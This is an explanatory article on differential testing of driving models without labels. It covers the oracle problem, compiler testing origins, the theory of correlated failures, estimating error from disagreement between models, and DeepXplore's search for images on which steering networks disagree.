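# Differential testing of driving models without labelled data

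## What differential testing is and why driving models are hard to test

Differential testing finds errors in software without knowing the correct outputs in advance. A tester gives the same input to two or more systems built for the same task and compares their outputs. If they differ, at least one of the systems may be wrong. Engineers first used the method on compilers and other conventional programs. Since about 2017, researchers have also applied it to driving models, learned systems that turn camera or other sensor data into a steering angle, a planned path or another driving command.

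Two driving models might be given the same camera frame of a bend in the road, and one might output 8 degrees of steering to the left while the other outputs 6 degrees to the right. The frame is unlabelled, meaning that no person or other trusted source has supplied the correct answer. A tester can still conclude that at least one model is probably wrong, because the road bends only one way, but the comparison alone doesn't show which one. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used this reasoning to search for errors in neural networks, including steering models, without manual labelling.

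### The oracle problem

Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is acceptable. Software engineers call this a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. According to the survey, researchers had spent nearly four decades learning to generate test inputs automatically, but that progress did not help them check the results. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge each output.

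Some failures can be detected without a label. A program that crashes has failed, whatever it was supposed to compute. A collision in a driving simulator is almost as clear a failure, although Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many published test methods create situations no vehicle could have handled, and then count the crash against the autopilot. When a model is tested on a single road image, there is no such clear sign of failure. The model outputs a number that looks like a steering angle, and only someone who knows the right angle can tell whether it is wrong.

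Programmers write the rules of a conventional program. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) point out in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that a learned program instead infers its rules from training data, so there may be no complete specification to test some of its critical behaviour against. Testers must then rely on labels, which are scarce for driving.

### Why labels are scarce

The situations most worth testing rarely occur. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of its own driving logs for unusual events such as debris on the road, cyclists losing control or emergency vehicles blocking a lane. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving roughly one mile in every 3,000. Public datasets have the same skew. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous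 driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) reports that straight driving and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. Anyone who labels frames at random will therefore spend nearly all their effort on driving that most models already handle.

Labelling driving video by hand also takes a lot of work. Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2025), in *EMT*, published about 57 minutes of dash-camera video from the Gulf region, with 576,374 boxes drawn around vehicles and people. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) uses an estimate of seven seconds of human work per box, and at that rate the 57 minutes would take more than 1,100 hours. However, the same paper estimates that automatic labelling takes about a five-thousandth of the time of human labelling and costs about a hundred-thousandth as much as a commercial annotation service,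 so the boxes are no longer the main expense. But a tester of driving models needs to know what the car should do about a cyclist, and a box records only where the cyclist is.

Labels of that kind still take careful human work. At Waymo, annotators first watch a clip and pick the moment when the driving decision becomes necessary. A prediction model proposes up to 64 paths, software narrows them to a dozen or fewer, and the raters choose three. Each path starts with ten points. Raters deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or poor progress. They may deduct more when a path has several faults.

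Waymo's raters score three paths because one scene can have several good paths. A driver who comes up behind a stopped bus may wait or pull out around it, and either can be sound. The usual error measure for planned paths is the average distance between the model's path and the single path that the recorded car drove, so a model that waits scores badly if the recorded driver overtook. Xu and colleagues compared this distance with the raters' scores across 19 submissions to their public leaderboard and found that the two were only mildly related. One model had one of the lowest distance errors but a rater score well below most of the others.

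### The recorded driver as a partial answer key

Driving data does include one label that nobody has to add by hand, which is what the human driver did. The Udacity dataset, from a public self-driving challenge, holds about 107,000 windscreen images, each with the steering-wheel angle the driver applied at that moment. Pei and colleagues trained their steering models on it. Such recordings can also expose gross errors on ordinary roads.

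Recorded steering angles are missing or scarce in two cases. First, if a tester darkens a frame, adds fog or covers part of the view, no driver ever reacted to the resulting picture. The tester can assume that the original angle still holds. This is an example of a metamorphic relation, a rule for how an output should change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way. The assumption is safe for a slightly darker road but doubtful for fog so thick that a sensible driver would slow down. Second, the recordings lack situations the driver never got into. Careful drivers seldom let a car drift towards the kerb, so there are few examples of how to steer back from the kerb, yet testers especially want to check what a model does once it has begun to drift.

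### Origins in compiler testing

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, gave the method its name and its standard description, drawing on work at the computer maker DIGITAL. The team there wrote a generator that produced random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers, and ran the results. If one compiler's version printed something different, crashed or never finished, the team had a possible bug. McKeeman presents this as a way to use machine time in place of human effort. Computers can easily run millions of tests, very few of which produce a difference if the software is any good, and engineers look only at those few. The testing exposed new bugs every day, most of them in the rival compilers that DIGITAL was using for comparison. One compiler evaluated the constant 1.1 as false, and another crashed on the number 1E1000.

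The idea spread to other software with several implementations, including Java virtual machines, file systems, antivirus scanners and the code that checks security certificates on the web. Elaine Weyuker had already coined the term "pseudo-oracle" in 1982 for a separately written program whose output is used to check the first program's. Muehlboeck and Henzinger describe the second program as an implicit specification, because both programs implement the same informal specification.

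Unlike driving researchers, though, C compiler testers have a written specification of correct behaviour, the C Standard. It deliberately leaves some behaviour undefined or up to the compiler, so two compilers may differ and both be right, which McKeeman lists as a source of false positives. To filter these out, the DIGITAL team regenerated each program that produced a difference, inserting checks around every arithmetic operation, and discarded the program if it did something the Standard doesn't define. For the remaining differences, an engineer could look up in the Standard what the program should have done.

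No document specifies the correct steering angle for a road image. Traffic law forbids some actions and requires others, but otherwise leaves the choice of path and speed to the driver. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners at nine firms in six countries and heard that acceptance criteria in industry also remain unclear, especially for when a system is "safe enough". So when two driving models disagree, the tester often has only human judgement to consult, and in some scenes human judges will accept both outputs.

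### Driving models and how engineers test them

The simplest driving model is a network that takes a camera image and outputs one number, the steering angle. Nvidia's DAVE-2 is the best-known design, and academic researchers often use it in experiments. Two steering angles are easy to compare by subtraction. However, such a network does not brake or plan, and a wrong angle on one frame may do no harm if the output for the next frame corrects it.

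Vehicle makers have traditionally built a modular stack, which Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* as a system with separate modules for perception, planning and control. A tester can compare the paths that two stacks choose at the end, or the objects they detect part-way through.

An end-to-end system replaces the modules with a single learned model that goes from sensor data to driving actions. Many current ones are planners, which output a path for the next few seconds as a series of points. Some of the newest also write out their reasoning first. Anyone comparing two of these has to decide whether to compare the text or the path, because Wagner and colleagues found that the action described in the text disagreed with the path in 50 to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model.

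Whatever the design, the test is either open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the model runs on recorded data, and its output does not affect its later input. If it steers too far left, the next frame still shows the road from where the recorded car was. Models are easy to compare this way because they all receive the same frames, but errors never build up. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions change its later input, so errors can build up. However, two models share the same input only at the start. Once one brakes and the other does not, they receive different scenes.

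Open-loop and closed-loop results agree only in part. Wagner and colleagues compared distance from a reference path, the common open-loop measure, with a closed-loop driving score and found a correlation of −0.45 (negative because a smaller distance should go with a higher score). A measure that allowed for several possible manoeuvres had a somewhat stronger correlation, at 0.59. Closed-loop results can also depend on where a run begins. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and report that most lacked "determinacy", the property that a system able to complete a manoeuvre from its starting state can also complete it from any state along the way. With autopilots like these, a single run of each is weak evidence that one drives better than the other.

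### What can be compared

A tester can compare independently built models, such as networks with different designs or from different teams. *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (2024) describes a variation for driving perception in which one model learns from labels and the other without them, so that they are less likely to share weaknesses. Independence matters because an error that all the models make in the same way produces no disagreement and goes undetected. Models from separate teams are often only partly independent, because the teams train on the same public data.

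Successive versions of one system make a second useful pair. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe how engineers at Google run the same input through two versions of a program. The old version is the reference model, the system that testers compare the one under test against. A difference may well be an improvement, since someone changed the system on purpose. The comparison shows where behaviour changed, and an engineer then has to separate the intended changes from the accidental ones.

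The last possibility is to compare copies of one model. Developers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch on large machines and then convert it to run on the small computer in the car. To make it fit, they may store its numbers at lower precision (quantisation), remove connections that contribute little (pruning) or train a smaller network to imitate it (distillation). One engineer interviewed by Song and colleagues said that models may behave differently after such conversion. Since the copy is meant to drive like the original, the tester has a clear standard that the other pairs lack. The standard is narrow, though, because a perfect copy reproduces every mistake in the original.

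### The basic procedure

The steps are much the same for all these pairs.

1. Choose the inputs. They may be recorded frames, altered images or simulated scenarios. Recordings need no labels, which opens up the large stores of data that vehicle fleets collect. *Label-Free Model Failure Detection* contrasts those stores with the usual evaluation set, for which developers hold back only 15 to 30% of a labelled dataset.

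2. Run every model on each input under the same conditions. A planner normally receives a route instruction as well as images, and if one model has orders to turn left and the other to go straight, their disagreement means nothing.

3. Compare the outputs against a tolerance, the size of difference below which two outputs count as the same. For steering models f and g and an image x, the tester flags x if |f(x) − g(x)| > τ, where τ is the tolerance. Counting left as positive, the two models at the guardrail differ by |8 − (−6)| = 14 degrees, so a tolerance of 5 degrees would flag the frame. McKeeman's team needed something similar for rounding errors and simply printed fewer digits. Driving models need it far more, because two separately trained networks will almost never output exactly the same number. For planned paths, Waymo's scoring rule gives an idea of scale. At normal speeds it treats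 a path as matching a rated one if, three seconds ahead, the two lie within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road. At walking pace it halves those distances.

4. Rank what remains, usually by the size of the difference, and group the near-duplicates. McKeeman found that random testing turns up the same bug again and again until somebody fixes it, and consecutive video frames make the repetition worse.

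5. Inspect the top of the list. A person looks at each case and decides whether one model was wrong, or both, or neither. This is labelling after all, but of a few hundred selected inputs in place of a few million. The inspector also has to ask whether the input matters. DIGITAL's compiler developers used to dismiss bug reports from random programs with "Nobody would do that", and McKeeman conceded that they had a point.

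## What disagreement between models proves

What a disagreement proves depends on how many answers are acceptable for the frame and on how often the models make the same mistake.

### Counting the cases

For any pair of models and any frame with only one right answer, there are four possibilities:

- Both models are right. Their outputs match and the tester sees nothing.
- One model is right and the other is wrong. The outputs differ and the tester flags the frame.
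- Both models are wrong in different ways. The tester flags the frame, but neither output is a guide to the right answer.
- Both models are wrong in the same way. The outputs match, and the shared mistake goes unnoticed.

The arithmetic is simplest for a two-way decision, such as whether to brake. Two wrong models must then give the same wrong answer, so every disagreement means that exactly one model is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two models' error rates, e₁₂ the share of frames on which both are wrong, and D the share on which they disagree. The first model is wrong alone on e₁ − e₁₂ of the frames and the second on e₂ − e₁₂, which gives

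D = (e₁ − e₁₂) + (e₂ − e₁₂) = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂.

Since e₁₂ cannot be negative, the disagreement rate D is at most e₁ + e₂, the sum of the two models' error rates. If two models disagree on 800 of 10,000 unlabelled frames, their error rates over all 10,000 add up to at least 8%, and the worse model is wrong on at least 4%.

Disagreement alone sets no upper bound on the models' error rates, because two models that never disagree may both be perfect or may both fail to brake for the same pedestrians. If the tester already knows how often the reference model errs on frames of this kind, there is an upper bound, since the two error rates can't differ by more than the disagreement rate D. Suppose a developer compresses a model that errs on 2% of frames, and the compressed copy disagrees with the original on 0.3%. The copy's error rate must then lie between 1.7% and 2.3%.

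With more than two possible answers, such as left, straight on and right, two wrong models may also disagree with each other. The formula becomes D = e₁ + e₂ − e₁₂ − s, where s is the share of frames on which both models give the same wrong answer. D is still a lower bound on e₁ + e₂, but both models are now wrong on some of the flagged frames.

### Steering angles and the acceptable range

Most frames have more than one acceptable steering angle. Suppose the acceptable angles for a frame form one unbroken range of width w. If two models' angles differ by more than w, at least one of them must be outside the range. The tester needs to know only w, which is much less information than a label would provide.

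The two models' outputs at the bend in the previous section differed by 14 degrees. If the acceptable range there is 4 degrees wide, at least one output is outside it. The range accounts for at most 4 of the 14 degrees, so the two outputs' distances from it add up to at least 10, and the worse output is at least 5 degrees outside. A small gap proves nothing, since two models one degree apart may both be steering toward the guardrail.

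The width changes from frame to frame, so it is hard to choose one tolerance for all of them. Suppose w is 2 degrees on a narrow bridge and 10 degrees at a wide, empty junction. A tolerance of 5 degrees would flag a 7-degree gap at the junction, where both models may be fine, and ignore a 4-degree gap on the bridge, where at least one of them must be wrong. To guarantee that every flag means at least one model is wrong, the tolerance must be at least as large as the widest range in the test set, but a tolerance that large misses many errors on narrow roads. In practice, testers accept some false alarms to find more errors.

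The argument fails when two separate manoeuvres are acceptable. Suppose a car can pass a crate in the middle of a wide lane by steering 4 to 8 degrees left or right, but hits it if it steers less than 4 degrees either way. If one model steers 6 degrees left and another 6 degrees right, they differ by 12 degrees, three times the width of either acceptable range, yet both avoid the crate. If one model steers 1 degree left and another 5 degrees left, they differ by only 4 degrees, but the first hits the crate. Any tolerance strict enough to flag the second pair would also flag the first.

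A gap of more than 16 degrees between two models still proves that at least one is wrong, because the outermost acceptable angles are 16 degrees apart, but few errors are that large. Averaging the models' outputs doesn't help, because 6 degrees left and 6 degrees right average to straight ahead, which steers the car into the crate. A tester can sort the outputs by manoeuvre and compare angles only within each group, but then someone has to judge which manoeuvres the scene allows, and that is most of the work of labelling it.

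### Why separately built models fail together

How much a comparison misses depends on e₁₂, the rate of joint error. Models built separately almost never fail independently, so e₁₂ almost never equals e₁ × e₂. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were studying a way to make critical software such as flight control more reliable, in which several teams write the same program and the finished versions vote on each output.

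Their model starts from everyone who might write a program to a given specification. Let t(x) be the share of all those programs that fail on input x. Pick two of the programs at random. Each fails on x with probability t(x), and because neither choice affects the other, both fail with probability t(x)². The overall rate of joint failure is the average of t² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. By the definition of variance, that is

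E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t).

The first term on the right is the rate that independence predicts. The second measures how much the difficulty varies from one input to another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than the 0.25 that independence predicts. The tosses are independent under either condition. They look linked only to someone who doesn't know which condition applies, because seeing one tail makes the condition that favours tails more likely.

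For driving models, the population is all the models that teams might train for the task, and t(x) is the share of them that would be wrong on frame x. This share may be close to zero on a straight, dry road and high when a low sun shines into the camera. If two teams use the same public training data, the population shrinks to models trained on that data, and t(x) may approach 1 wherever the data is misleading.

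### A worked example

Suppose each model makes a two-way decision on each of 10,000 frames and is wrong on 5% of them, which is 500 errors per model. In the first column of the table below, every frame is equally hard. In the second, all the errors fall on the hardest tenth of the frames, where t = 0.5. In the third, they all fall on one twentieth of the frames, where every model is wrong.

| | t = 0.05 everywhere | t = 0.5 on a tenth of frames | t = 1 on a twentieth of frames |
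|---|---|---|---|
| Frames on which both models are wrong | 25 (0.25%) | 250 (2.5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Frames on which the models disagree | 950 | 500 | 0 |
| Share of each model's errors exposed | 95% | 50% | 0% |

The error rate is the same in all three columns, but the comparison exposes nearly all the errors in the first, half in the second and none in the third. A tester without labels sees only the middle row. If disagreement falls from 950 frames to 500, the models may have improved, since two independent models that each err on about 2.6% of frames would also disagree on 500. It could equally be that the models are as bad as before but now make more of their mistakes on the same frames.

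In this model, the share of a model's errors that a second model exposes is 1 − E[t²]/E[t]. That share can be high even when the failures are far from independent. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of about 2 in 10,000, in which no input made more than a tenth of the programs fail. Two such programs would fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts, but comparing them would still expose 97% of each one's failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, gives a small invented example in which some inputs make 60 or 70% of programs fail. Joint failures there are about 110 times as common as under independence, but comparing two programs would expose only 36% of each one's failures.

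The multiple matters greatly to an engineer who wants a voting system to fail less than once in a billion runs. Eckhardt and Lee found that this would take seventeen versions in the same hypothetical population, while assuming independence suggests five. Inputs that most models get wrong are a bigger concern for a tester who only wants to find errors.

Those inputs also limit what a third model can add. When two models disagree, a tester can run a third and treat whichever model is outvoted as the wrong one. This works well in the first column of the table, where a majority of three is wrong on only about 0.7% of frames. In the second column, the majority is wrong on half of the hard frames, or 5% of all frames, which is no better than a single model. Voting to decide which model is wrong is then no more accurate than tossing a coin. On frames where more than half of the population of models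 is wrong, adding more models makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

All these rates are averages over many possible pairs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs even if pairs share some failures on average. Littlewood and colleagues show that, for a specific pair, e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂ plus the covariance of the two models' failures, which may be positive or negative.

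A tester also can't easily measure t(x), because that would take many separately built programs and a known right answer for each input. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* therefore treats the model as essentially conceptual. Neural networks make it easier to get many programs, because a developer can train a hundred networks from different random starting points with far less work than a hundred teams would need to write a program each. Those networks would still represent only one design and one dataset, and the developer would still need labels.

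### Using different methods on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If a program built by method A fails on input x with probability u(x), and one built by method B with probability v(x), the two fail together at the rate

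E[uv] = E[u] × E[v] + Cov(u, v).

Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, this covariance can be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose a camera model is wrong half the time on the tenth of frames with glare, and a lidar model is wrong half the time on a different tenth, those with heavy spray. Each model errs on 5% of frames, but they are never wrong together, so they disagree on 10% of frames and the comparison exposes every error. If half of each model's hard frames are also hard for the other, both are wrong on 1.25% of frames and the comparison exposes three quarters of each model's errors.

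Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and suggest that it may be a mathematical curiosity. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two existing sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other, though the review calls the negative case rather contrived. Different methods can still help when the covariance is positive, because a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the rates for a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions. This follows because (u − v)² is never negative, so E[uv] is at most the average of E[u²] and E[v²].

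A very different reference model may also be much less accurate, in which case a tester spends more time inspecting disagreements where the model under test is right. If the model under test errs on 5% of frames and the reference model errs independently on 20%, they disagree on 23% of frames, but the model under test is wrong in only about one in six of those cases. With a reference model that errs on 5%, the share is one in two.

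### Estimating an error rate without labels

So far disagreement has given only a lower bound. If two models have the same error rate e, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0 to 2e. Nakkiran and Bansal noticed in 2020 that for many pairs of trained classifiers, the disagreement rate is close to e. In a two-way decision, each model then shares about half of its errors with the other, as in the second column of the table.

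Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, tested whether the disagreement rate between two networks is still close to their error rate when both learn from the same data. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks with different training data and different starting weights had an average error rate of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of test images. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had an error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7%. The second comparison is more useful in practice because a developer can make it by training the same network twice on the same data.

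Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the networks, taken as a group, are calibrated. For the braking decision, suppose a very large number of trained networks vote on each frame. The group is calibrated if, for every q, braking is right on exactly a share q of the frames where a share q of the networks vote to brake.

The proof for two classes is short. Take the frames on which a share q of the networks vote to brake. Two networks picked at random disagree on these frames with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that braking is the right answer on the same share q of these frames. When braking is right, a randomly picked network is wrong with probability 1 − q, and when braking is not right, it is wrong with probability q. Its error rate on these frames is therefore also 2q(1 − q). This holds for every value of q, so the overall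 disagreement rate equals the overall error rate.

Without calibration, the disagreement rate can be a poor estimate of the error rate. If 80% of the networks predict braking on each frame in a group, pairs of networks disagree 32% of the time. Their average error rate is also 32% if braking is right on 80% of those frames, but it is 50% if braking is right on half of them and 80% if braking is never right.

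Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking calibration on new frames requires labels for those frames, and a tester who has the labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think calibration may be safe to assume when the test data resembles the training data.

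Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, even within CIFAR-10, and worse still on a related set of images from another source. The estimate is therefore least trustworthy when disagreement is high, which is when a tester most wants to rely on it. But they also found that the actual error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement may still track errors for reasons that the calibration theory doesn't explain.

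### Estimating errors in new conditions

Testers of driving models often have labels for ordinary conditions but none for a new city or for fog. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a pattern that lets testers use the old labels to estimate accuracy in new conditions. They compared hundreds of image classifiers on more than 20 pairs of datasets, each pairing familiar images with changed ones. On many pairs, a model's accuracy on the familiar images predicted its accuracy on the changed ones along a straight line. The rate at which two neural networks agreed, which can be measured without labels, followed nearly the same line from familiar to changed images.

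To use the pattern, a tester needs several networks and goes through four steps:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled frames from the familiar conditions.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees, in both the familiar and the new conditions.
3. Convert the percentages to a scale based on the bell curve, on which the points fit a straight line better, and fit a line to the agreement rates.
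4. Use that line to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate for the new conditions.

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the line fitted to agreement predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on clear images will have about 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%. A refined version of the method, which needs at least three networks, was off by 1.45 percentage points on average for fog and 1.3 for satellite photographs from new places and times. Using the agreement rate as the accuracy was off by 3.5 points for fog and 9 for the satellite photographs.

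The method did worse on tissue slides from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new camera positions, with an average error of about 5 points. On those two datasets the agreement rates didn't fall on a line either, which a tester can see without labels and take as a warning. The calibration argument provides no such warning. Baek and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal.

An average error of 1.3 percentage points is small for a classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to 87%. It is far too large for a driving model that makes a dangerous mistake on one frame in a thousand, because it is thirteen times the rate of those mistakes. The method could detect a severe drop in such a model's performance in fog, but it could not show that the model is safe there.

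### What carries over to steering

The lower bound carries over almost unchanged. Assume for the moment that each frame has one correct angle, and let a and b be the two models' errors in degrees. The gap between their outputs is a − b, and its mean square is

E[(a − b)²] = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab].

This has the same form as the formula for D, and the last term again measures what the errors have in common. If the typical gap (the square root of the mean square) is 4 degrees, at least one model has a typical error of 2 degrees or more. An error that both models share cancels out, so two models that always steer 3 degrees too far left will never disagree because of that error.

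The formulas for joint failure also hold, provided the tester counts any angle outside the acceptable range as a failure. But the link between failure and disagreement changes. If one model steers too far left and the other too far right, the tester flags the frame even though both have failed. If one angle is just inside the range and the other just outside, the gap may be too small to flag. The exact equation therefore no longer holds, but the share of flagged frames is still a lower bound on e₁ + e₂ when the acceptable angles form a single range and the tolerance is at least as wide as that range.

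Jiang and colleagues' equality is harder to transfer to steering because their theorem is about classes. A steering version would need the correct angle to behave like the output of one more network from the group. If the correct angle is whatever the recorded driver did, drivers would have to vary around the networks' average as much as the networks vary among themselves. There is little reason to expect this, because training for the smallest squared error pushes every network towards the same average angle. The networks will probably cluster more tightly than drivers do, and their disagreement will understate the error.

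The straight-line pattern has some support for continuous outputs. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) measured disagreement as a mean squared difference and analysed a simplified neural network in which only the last layer learns. They proved that disagreement in new conditions is a linear function of disagreement in familiar ones, with the same slope as the line for the models' errors. The result holds exactly when the hidden layer has more units than there are training examples and training puts no penalty on large weights. With a penalty it holds approximately, and with fewer units than examples it fails. It also fails for two networks that share a random first layer and differ only in their training data.

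Even where the slopes match, the two lines may have different intercepts. A tester could then predict how much more the error rises in fog for a weak model than for a strong one, but not how large either error will be. It isn't clear whether the difference in intercepts comes from the continuous output or from the simplified network. Baek and colleagues had found that the two lines coincide for full neural networks but not for other classifiers, including this simplified kind. Neither group tested steering models.

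Lee and colleagues also ran experiments on three image datasets. Disagreement followed a line on all three, but the actual errors showed no clear line on two of them. They attribute this to a change in the relation between images and correct answers, which disagreement cannot reveal because it is measured without the correct answers. Similarly, two driving models trained in France might both keep to the right in Britain, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

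## Experiments that search for images on which steering models disagree

Two steering models that both drive well will agree on most recorded frames, so a tester who only replays recordings may find few disagreements. The tester can instead alter a recorded frame until the models disagree. DeepXplore, a program by Pei and colleagues, does this automatically. It is a white-box tool, meaning it needs access to the models' weights and internal values as well as their outputs.

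### How DeepXplore searches

Pei and colleagues describe the search for classifiers, networks that output a probability for each possible class. Suppose three networks sort pictures into cars and faces. The program then works as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled picture, the seed, to which all three networks give the same class.
2. Pick one network at random. The aim is to change this network's answer while the other two keep theirs.
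3. Calculate the gradient of an objective, given below, with respect to the picture. For every pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the objective rises as that pixel gets brighter.
4. Adjust the gradient so that the new picture will stay within limits set by the tester.
5. Multiply the adjusted gradient by a step size and add it to the picture.
6. Run all three networks on the result. If the picked network now gives a different class from the others, save the picture and move on to the next seed. Otherwise go back to step 3.

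Steps 3 to 5 are known as gradient ascent. Training a network also uses gradients, but DeepXplore uses them to adjust the image instead of the network's weights.

If the program has picked the first network, the objective for a picture x is

F₂(x) + F₃(x) − λ₁F₁(x) + λ₂n(x).

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the probabilities that the three networks assign to the original class. The last term, n(x), is the output of one neuron that no earlier test picture has activated. The weight λ₁ controls how strongly the search favours lowering the first network's probability over keeping the other two high, and λ₂ controls how strongly it favours activating new neurons.

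Without the neuron term and with λ₁ set to 1, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9 if all three networks give the seed image a probability of 0.9 of being a car. After some steps, the first network might give "car" a probability of 0.4 and classify the image as a face, while the other two give "car" 0.85. The objective would then have risen to 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.4 = 1.3.

A steering model outputs an angle instead of class probabilities. The natural way to adapt the search would be to push one model's angle down and the others' up, and save the image once the gap exceeds a tolerance. Pei and colleagues do not state how they adapted the objective to steering or how large a gap they counted as a difference, so their driving results can't be converted into degrees.

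### Limits on the altered images

If the search could change every pixel freely, it might produce meaningless noise. Pei and colleagues therefore used three kinds of limit, each meant to imitate something that happens to a real camera:

- **Lighting.** The program may only make the whole image brighter or darker, by changing every pixel by the same amount. The average of the gradient determines which.
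- **One rectangle.** The program may change only the pixels inside a single small rectangle, which it can place anywhere. This stands for an object or an attacker blocking part of the lens.
- **Many small patches.** The program may darken several tiny squares, which stand for dirt on the lens.

The lighting limit makes the search very simple because the program can only brighten or darken the seed image, and the gradient is needed only to choose between the two. With the step size of 10 that Pei and colleagues used for driving, and pixel values from 0 to 255, about 25 steps separate a black image from a white one, so a tester could try them all. Gradients are much more useful for the other two limits, where the number of possible images is enormous.

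### Neuron coverage

The second half of the objective serves a measure that Pei and colleagues introduced, neuron coverage. It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold t:

coverage = (number of neurons n for which some input x in the test set gives out(n, x) > t) / (number of neurons).

The paper's coverage formula has "for all" inputs where it should have "for some". Suppose a network has eight neurons, and one picture activates five of them while another activates four, including two of the same ones. Together the pictures cover seven neurons. The printed formula would count only the two that both pictures activate, so adding pictures to a test set could never raise its coverage. The paper's written explanation and algorithm both use "for some".

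Neuron coverage is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is useless for neural networks because almost any input runs all the code. In the experiments, ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code of every network but activated only 2.5 to 3.9% of the neurons in the driving models, at an activation threshold of 0.75. Pei and colleagues reasoned that neurons that no test has activated may hold unchecked rules. They also expected neuron coverage to stop the search from finding the same fault repeatedly.

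### The driving experiment

The driving models were three variants of DAVE-2. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes Nvidia's original system, in which each training image was paired with the human driver's steering command at that moment. Nvidia's engineers added images that showed the car off-centre or pointing the wrong way, and adjusted the command for each so that it would bring the car back within two seconds. They explain that without such examples the car would slowly drift off the road.

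Pei and colleagues trained their variants on 101,396 images from the Udacity dataset and kept the other 5,614 for testing. One variant uses Nvidia's design. Another removes a layer that rescales the numbers passing through the network, and starts training from differently scaled random weights. The third has fewer layers and is trained with some neurons randomly switched off, to prevent it from memorising its examples. All three have related designs and were trained on data from the same drivers on the same roads, so frames that are hard for one are likely to be hard for the others.

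The paper gives the models' accuracy as 99.91%, 99.94% and 99.96%, but these figures are one minus the mean squared error, a measure on which almost any steering model scores high. Following *DeepTest* (2017), another method for testing steering models, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) treats the Udacity angles as numbers between −1 and +1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees. On that scale, a model that was 2.5 degrees off on every frame would score 99%, and the reported figures would correspond to typical errors of about 0.5 to 0.75 degrees.

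For each run, the program started from 2,000 randomly chosen test images and could change only the lighting. It found 1,720 difference-inducing inputs for the first variant, 1,866 for the second and 1,930 for the third. The program leaves a seed image as soon as it finds a difference, so these counts suggest that between 86% and 97% of the seeds produced a difference.

The search took about half a second on a laptop to find the first image on which the models disagreed. This time stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 seconds as the step size varied from 0.01 to 100. If the search had needed to move far from its seed image, the smallest steps should have made it much slower. Either the models were already close to disagreeing on many seeds, or fixed overheads took up most of the half second.

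The paper's best-known example is a pair of images of the same bend. The DAVE-2 model correctly steers left on the original, but on a slightly darker copy it steers right, towards the guardrail. Pei and colleagues describe this as a crash, although the test was open-loop and no car, real or simulated, moved. It is still clearly an error, because slightly dimmer light doesn't change which way a road bends. Comparing the model's two answers would also have revealed the error without a second model.

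The other differences are harder to interpret. Pei and colleagues call them erroneous behaviours, but they report no human check of the thousands of driving images, so the totals count disagreements, not confirmed errors. They also state no tolerance, so it is unclear how many disagreements are opposite turns, as in the guardrail example, and how many are small gaps between two acceptable angles.

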